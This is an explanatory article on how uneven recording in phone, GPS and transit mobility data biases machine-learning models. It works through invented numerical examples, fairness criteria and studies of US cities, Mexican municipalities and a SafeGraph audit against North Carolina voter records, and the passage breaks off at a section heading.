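# Fairness and bias in machine-learning models trained on human mobility data

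## How movement is recorded and how bias reaches a model

Human mobility data are records of where people were at particular times. Phones, apps and ticketing systems produce most of them, usually as a by-product of billing, service or marketing. Planners, transport companies and health agencies use these records to build models that forecast crowds, traffic, demand for shared bicycles and the spread of disease. Some people leave hundreds of location points a day and others leave none, so a model built on such data can work less well for people with few or no records. In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the truth that more data of the same kind would not close. Fairness concerns how a model's errors or benefits are distributed across groups of people.

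### The records

A call detail record is an entry in a phone operator's log that gives the time of a call or text and the cell tower that carried it. Operators keep these logs for billing, and researchers infer a trip when the same phone connects to one tower and then another. The location is only as precise as the spacing of the towers allows. Tonetto, Mohan and colleagues (2024) put that precision at between 100 metres and 10 kilometres in *Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research*. But a single operator may cover a whole country, and its log includes people whose phones run no apps. Some operators also log data sessions and the background signals between phone and network, which gives a fuller trail.

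A GPS panel is a set of location points from the smartphones of people who let an app read their position. A data company usually assembles it. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such company, Veraset, gathers points through partnerships with app makers and other data firms that obtain users' consent. Each point has a latitude, longitude, time and anonymous device number. GPS is accurate to tens of metres, so an analyst can often match a stop to a point of interest, which is a named place such as a shop, school or park.

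Check-ins come from social networks such as Foursquare and Gowalla, where users announce that they are at a named place. They identify the place precisely but cover little of the rest of the day, since few people check in during routine errands. Transit agencies collect travel-card data when passengers tap a card on boarding and, in some systems, again on leaving. Each tap records the exact stop and minute. The data leave out people who walk, drive or pay cash, and where passengers do not tap out, analysts have to guess where they got off.

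### What people build on them

*A Survey on Deep Learning for Human Mobility* (Luca, Barlacchi and colleagues, 2020) defines the main prediction tasks. Next-location prediction takes one person's trajectory, a time-ordered list of places, and ranks the places where that person may go next. Crowd-flow prediction divides a city into tiles and forecasts how many people will enter and leave each one. Forecasting demand for bicycles or ride-hailing is a similar task. Flow generation estimates the number of trips between two places from their characteristics and the distance between them, without any observed flows. The gravity model, an old and simple method for this, assumes that flows grow with the two populations and shrink with distance.

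Much of the research on next-location prediction uses a few public collections of check-ins and GPS traces, including taxi traces from Porto and San Francisco. Researchers have since begun using large language models for the task. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026) reviews systems that rewrite a person's past visits as text and ask a language model to continue the pattern, and others that fine-tune the model on mobility data. Such a model has general knowledge about places and daily routines, but it still depends on a person's record for information about that person.

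Health agencies use movement data in two ways. A case forecast is a learned model that takes past infections and recent movement as inputs, and training sets how much weight each gets. An epidemic simulation need not learn anything from the movement data. In a metapopulation model, each district has its own susceptible, infected and recovered residents, and travel carries the infection between districts. The modeller enters the travel flows as given. If the recorded flow between two districts is too low, the simulated disease tends to arrive too late, and there is no training step that might detect the error.

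### One trip, from the street to a prediction

A woman who cleans offices at night might leave her suburb at nine in the evening, ride two buses to the city centre, and go home at dawn. Her trip into the city can drop out of the data at several points.

A person may be missing from an operator's data because she has no phone or uses a rival operator's SIM card. *Biases in Human Mobility Data Impact Epidemic Modeling* (Schlosser, Sekara and colleagues, 2021) measured coverage, the number of an operator's users in a district divided by the number of residents, and found that some districts had zero coverage. Phone ownership is less of an obstacle in rich countries. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) cites a figure of 91 smartphone owners per 100 adults in the United States.

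A smartphone owner appears in a GPS panel only if she has installed one of the apps that supply it and let that app read her location. Coverage depends a good deal on the app. Cabrera and colleagues found that in Mexico, Facebook covered between ten and a hundred times as many residents as Veraset's mixture of apps, whose users were concentrated in larger and wealthier places.

Even if the cleaner is in the data, her trips appear only if her phone leaves records along the way. The same bus journey across four tower areas can look different in a call log depending on when she texts. If she sends a text in each area, the log shows three short trips. If she texts once from home and once from work, it shows one long trip, and if she texts only from work, it shows none. Where calls and texts cost money, poorer people may ration them, so that a larger share of their trips goes unrecorded. GPS panels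 also have gaps. Sanchez, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) explain in *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* that many apps report a position only while in use, and that phones restrict location services when the battery is low, the handset is idle or walls block the signal. These gaps are worst late in the day, when the cleaner travels.

Two biases distort mobility data. Access bias arises because some people have no device, app or operator that puts them in the data. Data generation bias arises because the people who are in the data produce unequal numbers of records. Schlosser and colleagues introduced the term in a study of phone records from three countries. Den Nijs and colleagues call the same bias data production bias, and they found that records were distributed more unequally than income in several US cities.

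Cleaning the data can entirely remove people affected by the second kind of distortion. Analysts commonly drop people with few points, because a trail with long gaps is hard to interpret. Den Nijs and colleagues required more than 30 points a month, which is mild by the standards of the field. Tonetto and colleagues reviewed 149 datasets, and the 43 that had counts of people before and after filtering had lost 62% of their people on average.

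Next the analyst needs to know where the cleaner lives. The usual method picks the place where a phone most often appears at night. For the Veraset data, Cabrera and colleagues used the municipality with the most records between midnight and five in the morning. The cleaner is at work during those hours, so the same rule applied to smaller areas would place her home in the business district. The method works well for most people. De Sojo, Lucchini and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection*, tested an algorithm on more than 5,100 people whose homes and workplaces they knew, and it found up to 97% of the homes. They also report that stricter settings raise accuracy but discard more users. Verma, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data*, compared five algorithms and found that all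 of them did worse on devices with poorer data. The choice of algorithm also changed the apparent link between movement and socioeconomic status.

The data holder then adds up the trips in a table of origin–destination flows, the number of trips from each area to each other area in a given period. To protect privacy, it deletes small counts. Meta, for instance, removes any count below ten users, adds random noise and smooths the result across neighbouring cells. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023) gives the general rule that, with a threshold of τ, the published table contains no count between 1 and τ − 1. These deletions compound the earlier losses. If 160 people travel from the cleaner's suburb to the centre and coverage is 10%, the table shows 16 of them. At 5% coverage the count is 8, and with Meta's threshold the cell is left blank, so a modeller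 cannot safely read a blank as zero. *Reliability-Aware Refinement of High-Resolution Human Mobility Origin-Destination Tables under Sparsity and Suppression* (2026) notes that such gaps depend on the size of the flow itself, so an analyst cannot treat them as values missing at random.

A standard training procedure reduces the average error over all the remaining records, so a person with 100 records counts 100 times as much as a person with one. This weighting is explicit in federated learning, in which each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server. In the common version that Belal, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Survey of Federated Learning Models for Spatial-Temporal Mobility Applications*, the server multiplies each phone's contribution by its number of records. But the number of records doesn't fully determine a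 person's influence on the model. Mashhadi, Kyllo and Parizi (2022) point out in *Fairness in Federated Learning for Spatial-Temporal Applications* that someone who hardly leaves the house and a taxi driver can have the same number of points, but a model learns far more about the city from the driver's.

### How large the error is in an average

The simplest model is an average, and for an average the effect of uneven recording has an exact form. Let y be the behaviour of interest, say a person's typical trip length, and let π be how intensively the data record that person, meaning the expected number of records. Pool all the records and each person counts in proportion to π, so the pooled average tends towards mean(π × y) / mean(π). Subtracting the true average, mean(y), leaves

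bias = Cov(π, y) / mean(π)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with high π also tend to have high y. Survey statisticians know this result from the study of people who do not answer questionnaires. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives it for web surveys that anyone may join, with π as the probability that a person takes part. Reading π as a number of records extends it to phones.

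An example with invented numbers shows the size of the thing. Two groups make equally many trips.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 50% | 50% |
| Mean trip length | 12 km | 6 km |
| Coverage | 10% | 5% |
| Records per covered person | 100 | 40 |
| Records per resident (π) | 10 | 2 |
| Share of all records | 83% | 17% |

The true mean is 9 km, but the pooled mean is (10 × 12 + 2 × 6) / 12 = 11 km, a bias of 2 km. The formula gives the same result. π is 4 above or below its average of 6, and y is 3 km above or below its average of 9 km. They are high or low together, so the covariance is 4 × 3 = 12 and the bias is 12 / 6 = 2 km.

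If the coverage rates are known, scaling each group up to its full population removes the access bias. The weights are still 100 to 40, however, so group A supplies 71% of the total and the mean falls only to about 10.3 km. Correcting only the records per person would give 10 km, and making both corrections would give 9 km. A more common remedy is post-stratification, the basis of *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026), which estimates the quantity within each population group and then averages the estimates using census shares as weights. Here it would also give 9 km, because everyone within a group is alike. If heavy and light recorders within a group travel differently, the covariance formula applies again within that group and some bias remains.

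The result depends on the assumption that the groups make equally many trips. If group A really travelled more often, its extra trips should count toward the mean trip length, and π would have to be the chance that any single trip enters the data. Analysts with only phone records cannot easily tell a group that travels more from one that leaves more records per trip.

People with no device have π = 0. Bethlehem gives a separate formula for them, in which the bias equals the missing share of the population times the difference in means between people in the data and people missing from it. If 9% of adults have no smartphone and travel 4 km on average, while smartphone owners travel 10 km, the estimated average is about half a kilometre too high. The missing share falls as access spreads, but Bethlehem warns that those still missing may differ more and more from everyone else.

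Collecting data on more people does not by itself remove this bias. If both coverage rates in the table were halved, or multiplied by five, the pooled mean would still be 11 km. *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity* (Bethlehem, 2012) compares a Dutch web survey that 170,000 people chose to answer with an ordinary random survey that had a 60% response rate. The largest possible bias was more than ten times as large in the web survey. Real data seldom come close to that maximum, but even a weak correlation between being in the data and the behaviour measured makes the mean much less accurate. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews a related identity by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which can be used to calculate how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate mean. For a dataset that covers 5% of the population, counts each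 person once and has a correlation of 0.01, that number is about 530, and it is almost the same whether the city has one million people or ten million.

The formula also shows that an average is unbiased if π is the same for everyone, or if π varies but is uncorrelated with y. If both groups in the table were to travel 9 km, the pooled mean would be right even with 83% of the records from one group. Real data can come close to this case. Sanchez and colleagues compared phone records from 1.8 million devices in 11 US cities with a national time-use survey and found mismatches that varied by hour of the day and by income. They reweighted the phone data to fit the survey and recalculated a measure, from 0 to 1, of the extent to which people of different incomes visit separate places. The average changed by 0.003 for restaurants and cafés and by 0.02 for gyms, but the noon value at one café in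 Boston rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

Whether incomplete coverage is harmless depends on the quantity being estimated. The same records may be reliable for a citywide average but poor for a single place or a late hour. They are never reliable for raw counts, because even perfectly uniform coverage of 5% makes every flow appear one-twentieth of its true size.

How much an imbalance in the data leads to unequal error in a predictive model depends on whether the model can distinguish the groups. If a model must predict one trip length for everybody and is trained to minimise squared error over the pooled records, it will predict 11 km, which misses group A's average by 1 km and group B's by 5 km. A prediction of 9 km would miss both by 3 km. A model with inputs that separate the groups, such as past trips or home neighbourhood, can predict 12 km for group A and 6 km for group B. Its estimate for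 group B is less certain because it rests on a fifth as many records, but it need not be biased towards group A's average.

### What would count as fair

Error parity requires a model to be equally accurate for each group. The single prediction of 11 km fails this standard badly. Mashhadi and colleagues propose comparing only people with similar mobility, because a taxi driver is harder to predict than an office commuter regardless of group. They calculate the share of people in each group for whom the model works, then take the ratio between groups. If the model works for 80% of regular commuters in one group and 60% in another, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that US discrimination law uses as a rule of thumb.

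The result of that comparison depends on what one holds fixed. For individuals, Mashhadi and colleagues suggest the number of data records as one option. Holding that number fixed would hide much of the harm. A model could be equally accurate for both groups among people with the same number of records, but work badly for people with few records, most of whom belong to one group.

Demographic parity requires that the model's output not depend on group. A bicycle-demand forecast would satisfy it by predicting equally many rides per resident in black and white neighbourhoods. It conflicts with accuracy whenever the groups actually differ, so the correct predictions of 12 and 6 km violate it. Whether this is a reason to reject parity depends on why the recorded figures differ. Mashhadi and colleagues use a distinction by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian between assuming that the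 groups are alike underneath and the data distort them, and assuming that the data can be taken at face value. If a poor district shows few rides because it has few docking stations and few smartphones, parity in the forecast corrects a distortion. If its residents are older and cycle less, parity sends bicycles where no one will ride them. The records alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

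Error parity also has a weakness here, because testers measure accuracy against recorded trips. The cleaner's unrecorded bus ride is not in the test set, so a model can have equal measured errors for every group and still be wrong about the people missing from the data.

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment, without reference to groups. For mobility, Mashhadi and colleagues take this to mean that people who move in similar ways should get equally accurate predictions. The difficulty is defining similarity. One of their two proposals compares people by how predictable their movements are in principle, calculated from how varied and irregular each trajectory is. The other turns each trajectory into a heat map and compares the images. When they tried the heat maps on 185 phone users, people looked more alike on a coarse grid than on a fine one, so the cell size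 partly determines who is owed equal treatment. *Position* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024), a paper on fairness and location, raises a similar problem about distance. Two homes may be equally far from a hospital by road but have very different travel times.

### Guessing groups from home areas

Measuring error parity or demographic parity requires knowing who belongs to which group, and mobility data rarely include that. The company that supplied den Nijs and colleagues had no demographic information on its users. Like most researchers, they inferred each person's home from night-time location points and used the poverty, education and ethnicity figures for the surrounding census tract (a US tract has a few thousand residents). Some studies keep the percentages, while others label everyone in the tract as part of its majority group. Area labels are informative in the United States because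 housing is so segregated, but they reveal less in more mixed cities. Saxena and colleagues trace the link between postcode and race in part to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans and insurance to whole neighbourhoods.

Even in a segregated city, the tract label understates differences between people. Suppose a model errs on 30% of poor people's trips and 20% of everyone else's. Its error rate is 27% in a tract where 70% of residents are poor and 23% in one where 30% are poor. An auditor who compares the two tracts finds a gap of 4 percentage points, although the gap between poor people and everyone else is 10.

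The same 27% and 23% would also appear if poverty had no effect on anyone's error rate but the first tract had fewer cell towers, which affected rich and poor residents equally. Figures for areas cannot distinguish the two explanations, because a pattern among places need not hold among the people in them. This is called the ecological inference problem. The remedies would also differ, since better reception would help if a lack of towers were the cause but do little if poverty were.

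Labelling people by their census tract introduces two further errors. First, the census describes all the residents of a tract, while the panel includes only those who own a smartphone and share their location. In a poor tract, these may well be the better-off residents. Second, people whose home the algorithm gets wrong, like the night cleaner, are given the label of the place where they work. Den Nijs and colleagues acknowledge that tract-level data limit what they can determine. They reject one alternative, inferring each person's characteristics from the movement traces, as a serious threat to privacy.

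Geographers have known since the 1930s that grouping the same points into larger units, or drawing the boundaries elsewhere, can change the patterns they show. They call this the modifiable areal unit problem. An auditor who finds an accuracy gap between poor and rich tracts may find a smaller one between postcodes, and perhaps none between counties.

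## How unevenly smartphones record people

The night cleaner of the previous section can be in a GPS panel and still leave so few points that her journeys hardly register. Den Nijs and colleagues measured how unevenly smartphones record people in the ten most populous US cities. Their GPS panel came from a data company that asked not to be named, and it covers April 2019, before the pandemic. The researchers placed homes by the usual night-time rule and kept only people with 30 to 100,000 points in the month, which left about 2 million people in some 10,000 census tracts.

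### Inequality between users

Researchers have summarised how unevenly smartphones record people with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It equals the sum of the differences between every pair of people's amounts, divided by the number of people times the total. For example, if five people's phones supply 2, 4, 10, 24 and 60 location points, the ten differences add up to 272, and five people times 100 points is 500, so the Gini coefficient is 272 / 500, or about 0.54.

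New York's Gini coefficient for data points was also 0.54, and as in the example, a fifth of the users supplied about 60% of the data. The city's coefficient for income is 0.55. In Philadelphia the coefficients were 0.60 for data points and 0.53 for income, and in most of the ten cities data points were distributed more unequally than income. Den Nijs and colleagues say the data points are more unequal than wealth, but they compare them with census figures for income. Wealth is usually much more concentrated than income, so the comparison does not support their claim about wealth.

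A Gini coefficient does not show who the heavy recorders are. In the example, it would be 0.54 whether the phone with 60 points belonged to a banker or a bus driver. Under the covariance formula in the previous section, unequal recording distorts an average only if heavy and light recorders behave differently.

In New York, Den Nijs and colleagues sorted smartphone users into 20 equal groups by number of recorded points and built a network of trips between tracts for each group. A tract with many connections in one network tended to have many in the others, but the number of trips on each connection correlated only weakly between the users with the most points and the rest. Some of that weakness may be noise, because people with few points leave few trips to count. But the users with the most points also made far fewer trips in Manhattan than those with the fewest, and considerably more on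 Staten Island. A planner who pooled all the records would therefore give Staten Island's traffic too much weight.

### Which neighbourhoods produce less data

To find out whether the inequality followed social lines, the researchers tried to use census figures for poverty, ethnicity, education, age and sex to predict the number of data points from each tract's median user. For each city, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They scored each model on tracts left out of its training data, using R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for.

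They then calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each input, such as a tract's poverty rate, raised or lowered a prediction. In New York, a high poverty rate lowered the predicted volume by up to 13% relative to the city's median tract, and a low one raised it by up to 8%. Having a large share of Black residents lowered it by 5% to 13%, and having a small share raised it by up to 12%. Large shares of white or Asian residents were associated with more data.

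Poverty and a large Black population lowered the prediction in all ten cities, but by very different amounts. The largest reduction for poverty was 14.5% in Phoenix and 4.9% in San Jose. The largest reduction for the share of Black residents ranged from 16.4% in Los Angeles to 1.4% in San Jose. Education raised the prediction in some cities and lowered it in others, as the last column shows.

| City | R² of the city's own model | Largest effect of a high share of graduates |
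|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.52 | −7% |
| Los Angeles | 0.50 | +10.3% |
| Chicago | 0.57 | +8.4% |
| Houston | 0.53 | +9.2% |
| Phoenix | 0.60 | +18.5% |
| Philadelphia | 0.45 | +6.2% |
| San Antonio | 0.65 | +24.6% |
| San Diego | 0.45 | +6.8% |
| Dallas | 0.56 | +18.6% |
| San Jose | 0.37 | +1.6% |

The negative figure for New York surprised the researchers, since graduates are more likely to own smartphones. But the model already accounts for each tract's poverty rate and ethnic make-up, so the figure need not mean that graduate neighbourhoods produce less data overall. The separate effects of poverty and race are uncertain for the same reason. In segregated cities the two often overlap in the same tracts, and a model can attribute their joint effect to either.

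An R² of about 0.5 also describes variation between tract medians, not between people. Individual users ranged from about 30 points to nearly 100,000, so a 13% shift in a tract's median is small by comparison. Most of the inequality measured by the Gini coefficient is probably between people in the same tract, where census figures cannot explain it. The neighbourhood effects still matter because they are consistent in direction.

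### Moving a model from one city to another

If poverty and race affected smartphone data the same way everywhere, an analyst could estimate the effect once and correct any city's data. Den Nijs and colleagues tested this by training a model on each of ten cities and applying it to the other nine. Models were generally most accurate in the city they were trained on, though the Los Angeles model predicted San Antonio better than it predicted unseen tracts in Los Angeles. How well one city's model predicted a second city did not indicate how well the second city's model predicted the first.

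A model trained on nine pooled cities usually predicted the tenth less well than a model trained on the tenth city's own tracts. The pooled model was about as good in Houston and slightly better in San Jose, where R² rose from 0.37 to 0.41. Variety in the training data helped very little. For New York, a model trained on Chicago alone did better than the one trained on all nine other cities.

The researchers suspect from this that a universal method of removing the bias is not feasible. Their results support a weaker claim, because some of the pattern carries over between cities. For five of the ten cities, the pooled model predicted the unseen city at least as well as it had predicted held-out tracts in the cities it was trained on. But the test was lenient, because the researchers allowed a linear rescaling of the predictions before scoring them. A model could therefore score well even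 if it got the new city's general level of recording wrong, whereas a correction factor would have to get that level right too.

### Two sources in Mexico

The data for the ten US cities came from a single provider, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is specific to that provider. Cabrera and colleagues compared two sources, Facebook's location data and Veraset's multi-app panel, with the 2020 census in all 2,478 Mexican municipalities. For Facebook, they used average night-time user numbers from the 45 days before 10 March 2020. For Veraset, they counted devices by home municipality in the week starting 15 March, the census reference date.

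Their measure of bias is b = 1 − c, where c is coverage, the share of residents a source includes. A municipality of 50,000 people with 10,000 Facebook users has a coverage of 0.2 and a bias of 0.8. By this definition, a source that included exactly 5% of residents everywhere would have a bias of 0.95 in every municipality, yet it would show the municipalities' relative sizes accurately. The variation in bias between municipalities therefore matters more than its level, and the two sources differed in this variation.

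| | Facebook | Veraset |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of coverage | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Coverage in a municipality ten times as populous | 1.07 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| Moran's I (similarity of neighbours) | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| R² on unseen regions, local characteristics only | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| R² on unseen regions, adding bias in the ten nearest municipalities | 0.18 | 0.70 |

These Gini coefficients describe coverage across places, so they can't be compared with the 0.54 for individual New Yorkers. The second row, derived from the curves Cabrera and colleagues fitted to coverage and population, shows how strongly Veraset's users were concentrated in larger places.

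Moran's I measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. It is near 0 if neighbours are no more alike than places picked at random, and near 1 if each place closely matches the average of those around it. Veraset's value of 0.62 reflects broad regions of uniformly poor or good coverage. Facebook's gaps were more scattered, and its clusters lay in different parts of the country.

Clustering of this kind makes it easy to overrate a predictive model. If the test municipalities are chosen at random, most have neighbours in the training data, and the model can do well by reproducing their neighbours' values. Cabrera and colleagues avoided this with spatial block cross-validation, which divides the map into blocks and holds out whole blocks at a time. They predicted bias from 25 municipal characteristics, including income, schooling, age structure and internet access, using XGBoost,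 which builds decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. For Veraset, R² was 0.78 with a random split but 0.65 with blocks.

Income, education, car ownership, mobile phones and internet access were the best predictors of bias in the Veraset data, and higher levels of each went with better coverage. For Facebook, the best predictors were population size, the number of homes and the shares of children and young adults, while internet access was less important. The Facebook ranking is much less reliable, because the model behind it explained only 11% of the variation in unseen regions. The model did better at ranking municipalities, with a rank correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual bias, but it could not predict the size of the bias.

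Adding the bias of nearby municipalities as an input improved the predictions for both sources, so the census variables leave out some regional influence. This helps only where somebody has already measured that bias, and a region without a usable census would lack those measurements too.

Veraset and Facebook partly agree on which Mexican municipalities are better covered. A municipality with ten times the Veraset coverage of another typically had nearly three times the Facebook coverage. But Veraset's data alone would suggest that the poorer and less connected municipalities are the ones missing, while Facebook's alone would suggest a weaker pattern, related more to age and population. Neither pattern shows which people are missing within a municipality.

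Combining data from many apps may not balance out the peculiarities of each. Cabrera and Rowe (2025), in *A systematic machine learning approach to measure and assess biases*, compared Facebook, Twitter and two multi-app panels with the 2021 UK census and found that the multi-app panels were not necessarily less biased. Of the two sources for Mexico, the multi-app one was clearly more uneven.

### Device counts that match the census

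Studies that use GPS panels often address doubts about whether their data represent the population by reporting the correlation between the numbers of devices and residents across areas. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.75 for census tracts in Boston and New York, using data from the company Cuebiq. *Beyond Distance* (Weng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the correlation as its test of whether 25.4 million devices represent the population, and reports 0.64 for block groups, the census units below tracts, in 11 US metropolitan areas. The data company SafeGraph published similar correlations for its own panel, which the next section covers.

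A correlation between device counts and population shows only that areas with more residents tend to have more devices. For example, suppose four tracts have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 residents, and half the residents of each tract are over 60. A panel that covers 10% of the younger residents and none of the older ones would contain 100, 200, 300 and 400 devices. Its correlation with population would be 1, even though it excludes the older half of the population.

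The figure can also be high when coverage differs between areas, even though a comparison with the census should reveal that kind of bias. In the next example, also invented, a panel includes half as large a share of residents in poor counties as in rich ones.

| County | Residents | Coverage | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, small | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Rich, medium | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
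| Rich, large | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| Poor, small | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Poor, medium | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Poor, large | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |

The correlation between residents and devices is 0.92. It mostly reflects population, because the counties differ a hundredfold in population but only twofold in coverage. This is one reason correlations are higher for larger areas. Wang and Guo (2025), in *Time Profile of U.S. Neighborhoods*, found correlations of roughly 0.54 to 0.72 for tracts in a panel from the company Advan, but above 0.9 for counties and states, even though adding up the tracts did not make the panel fairer.

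For tracts, a correlation of 0.75 between population and device count is weak. In a truly random 5% sample, a tract of 2,000 people would supply about 100 devices, give or take 10, and a tract of 4,000 about 200, give or take 14. With so little chance variation, the correlation would be well above 0.9. A figure of 0.75 therefore suggests that coverage varies a good deal from tract to tract, but it doesn't identify which tracts are underrepresented.

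The number of devices in a smartphone panel can correlate closely with population even when the panel over- or under-represents some groups. Li, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales*, studied SafeGraph's panel from 2018 to 2022. Across counties, device counts and population correlated above 0.97 in urban areas and above 0.91 in rural ones. The researchers also estimated each group's share of the devices and compared it with the group's census share. In the median state, the estimated Black share was 8.8% too high in 2018 and 7.1% too low in 2022. Across states, the 2022 figures ranged from 16% too low to 46% too high.

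These estimates can miss bias within neighbourhoods. Li and colleagues had no information about the device owners, so they assumed that the devices in each block group had the same mix of ages, incomes and ethnicities as its residents. Their method can detect that a panel has too few devices in Black neighbourhoods, but not that it has too few Black users within a mixed neighbourhood. Applied to the four tracts above, it would find no bias against people over 60. Their evidence that older people were not generally under-represented after 2019 is therefore weak.

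Joseph and colleagues multiplied each tract's visits by its population divided by its number of devices, a common correction. This makes the weighted device counts match the census exactly, so the correlation between them is 1 regardless of who owns the phones. Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, point out that such scaling assumes the observed devices are representative of residents within each area. Joseph and colleagues also compared weekly visits to transport stops along three Boston bus routes with official passenger numbers and found correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. This is good evidence that the data track changes in total ridership, but it does not test who the riders are.

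The study estimates that free fares on one Boston bus route raised visits by residents of the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods by 23%. If the phone owners in those neighbourhoods are better off than their neighbours, the effect on the poorest residents could be larger or smaller than this, and neither check would reveal it.

Wang and Guo acknowledge that their aggregated data limit direct checks for demographic bias. They expect little harm because they calculate average time use per device, and they argue that uneven coverage mainly makes an average less precise. This holds only if the recorded residents of a tract spend their time the same way as the unrecorded ones. A count of devices also ignores data generation bias, since a phone with 31 points in a month counts as much as one with 90,000.

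### One correction for every place

The simplest remedy would be a fixed set of factors, estimated once, that give under-recorded groups more weight wherever they live. The education results show that a correction estimated in one city can worsen the bias in another. In San Antonio, a high share of graduates raised a tract's predicted data volume by up to 24.6%, so a correction made there would divide the records of such tracts by 1.246. In New York, the same characteristic lowered the volume by up to 7%. Applying the San Antonio correction there would turn a 7% shortfall into one of about 25% (0.93 / 1.246 ≈ 0.75).

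In Mexico, correction weights designed for one data source would fail on another, even within the same municipality. Weights that compensate for Veraset's thin coverage of poor places would over-represent those places in Facebook's data, which cover them more evenly. Weights also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that SafeGraph's panel fell from 13.4% of the US population in May 2022 to 4.9% in July, probably because the company lost a data supplier. Weights that counted Black residents less to correct the 2018 panel would have worsened their under-representation in 2022.

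Analysts could still use a common procedure and refit it for each city, source and period. Post-stratification completely removed data generation bias in the previous section's worked example, where people within each group travelled alike. Den Nijs and colleagues' claim that it cannot remedy this bias is therefore too strong as a general rule. A later section covers how well such methods work on real data. They all need a trustworthy local benchmark. Cabrera and colleagues had one because Mexico took a full census in the same month as their phone data, but many of the countries where phone data would be most useful have no recent census.

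## Testing smartphone visit counts against voter records in North Carolina

A census counts the people who live in a neighbourhood, but not those who visit a particular shop, clinic or park. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many health agencies got visit counts from SafeGraph, a US company that released much of its data for free. The data recorded visits by about 47 million devices to more than 6 million points of interest. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to study social distancing, and researchers used it to forecast cases. California's governor's office and cities including Los Angeles, San Francisco and Memphis used it to shape their COVID-19 policies. In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Guha and colleagues (2021) carried out what they believe was the first independent test of whether the data missed some groups more than others.

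### SafeGraph's own assessment

SafeGraph had already checked its panel in 2019 and concluded that the data were "well-sampled across demographic categories". The company did not know its users' ages or races, so it used demographic labels for block groups and compared the national totals with the census. Li and colleagues report that the totals for groups defined by race, education and income correlated above 0.99 with the census figures.

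According to SafeGraph's documentation, *Patterns*, each state's share of the panel was within three percentage points of its share of the US population. That is a loose standard for all but the largest states. North Carolina has about 3% of the population, so its share of the panel could have been nearly zero, or double its population share, and still have met the standard.

Coston and colleagues praised SafeGraph for publishing the analysis and its code, but they had several objections. The most serious was to the area labels. Even if 52% of Atlanta's residents are Black, the share of devices there that belong to Black people may differ. They also objected that SafeGraph examined one characteristic at a time. Suppose a panel covers young people better than old people and white people better than everyone else. If non-white residents are younger on average, their age partly offsets their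 poorer coverage, and a comparison by race alone understates the racial gap among people of the same age.

National totals can also hide large local errors. SafeGraph's device counts correlated with population at 0.966 across counties but only 0.176 across block groups. Stanford Future Bay's *Sampling bias*, a lesson from a university course in urban data analysis, gives two examples from the San Francisco area. One block group had 10,965 devices for 2,141 residents, which a SafeGraph employee attributed to a "GPS sink", a point where faulty location readings accumulate. Another, which contains a state prison, had one device for 2,818 residents. SafeGraph advised caution when analyzing only a few block groups, but officials were using the data to assess single places.

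### Voters as a benchmark

An election is one of the few occasions when a government records who went to a particular building and knows their age and race. North Carolina's records separate people who voted in person on election day from those who voted early or by post. Coston and colleagues obtained the records for the 2018 general election from L2, a company that compiles voter files, and used a state list to link each voter's precinct to a polling place. They then looked for those polling places among SafeGraph's points of interest.

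SafeGraph's matching service found a match for 77.6% of the state's polling places, but the researchers judged many of the matches unreliable. After they removed doubtful addresses, ambiguous matches and precincts whose names they could not reconcile, 30.1% of polling places remained. Dropping schools reduced this to 20.8%, or 558 polling places with 539,607 voters. These voters still resembled those in the full voter file: 25% were over 65, compared with 26% in the full file, and 70% were white, compared with 71%.

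A church hall or community centre has other visitors on election day, so the researchers estimated its ordinary traffic from the days before and after. Their measure of coverage was

coverage = (election-day visits − average visits on the two adjacent days) / number of voters

If SafeGraph recorded 12 visits to a hall on Monday, 30 on election day and 8 on Wednesday, the ordinary traffic would be 10, the average of Monday and Wednesday, and the extra traffic would be 20. With 1,000 voters, coverage would be 2%. Schools did not suit this method because their traffic varies with holidays and sports events, and the subtraction gave some schools a negative number of voters.

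The researchers then ranked the polling places by coverage and by the share of voters over 65, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did the same for the share of non-white voters. A rank correlation is 1 if the rankings agree exactly, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If SafeGraph missed voters at random, both correlations should be close to 0.

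The buildings used as polling places could also produce a correlation. Perhaps older people vote at quiet fire stations and younger people at busy community centres, where ordinary traffic is harder to subtract. To check, the researchers ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation with visits from 40 other weekdays in October and November but the same election-day voter records. No one was voting on those days, so a strong correlation on many of them would suggest that the buildings were responsible.

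### Coverage by age and race

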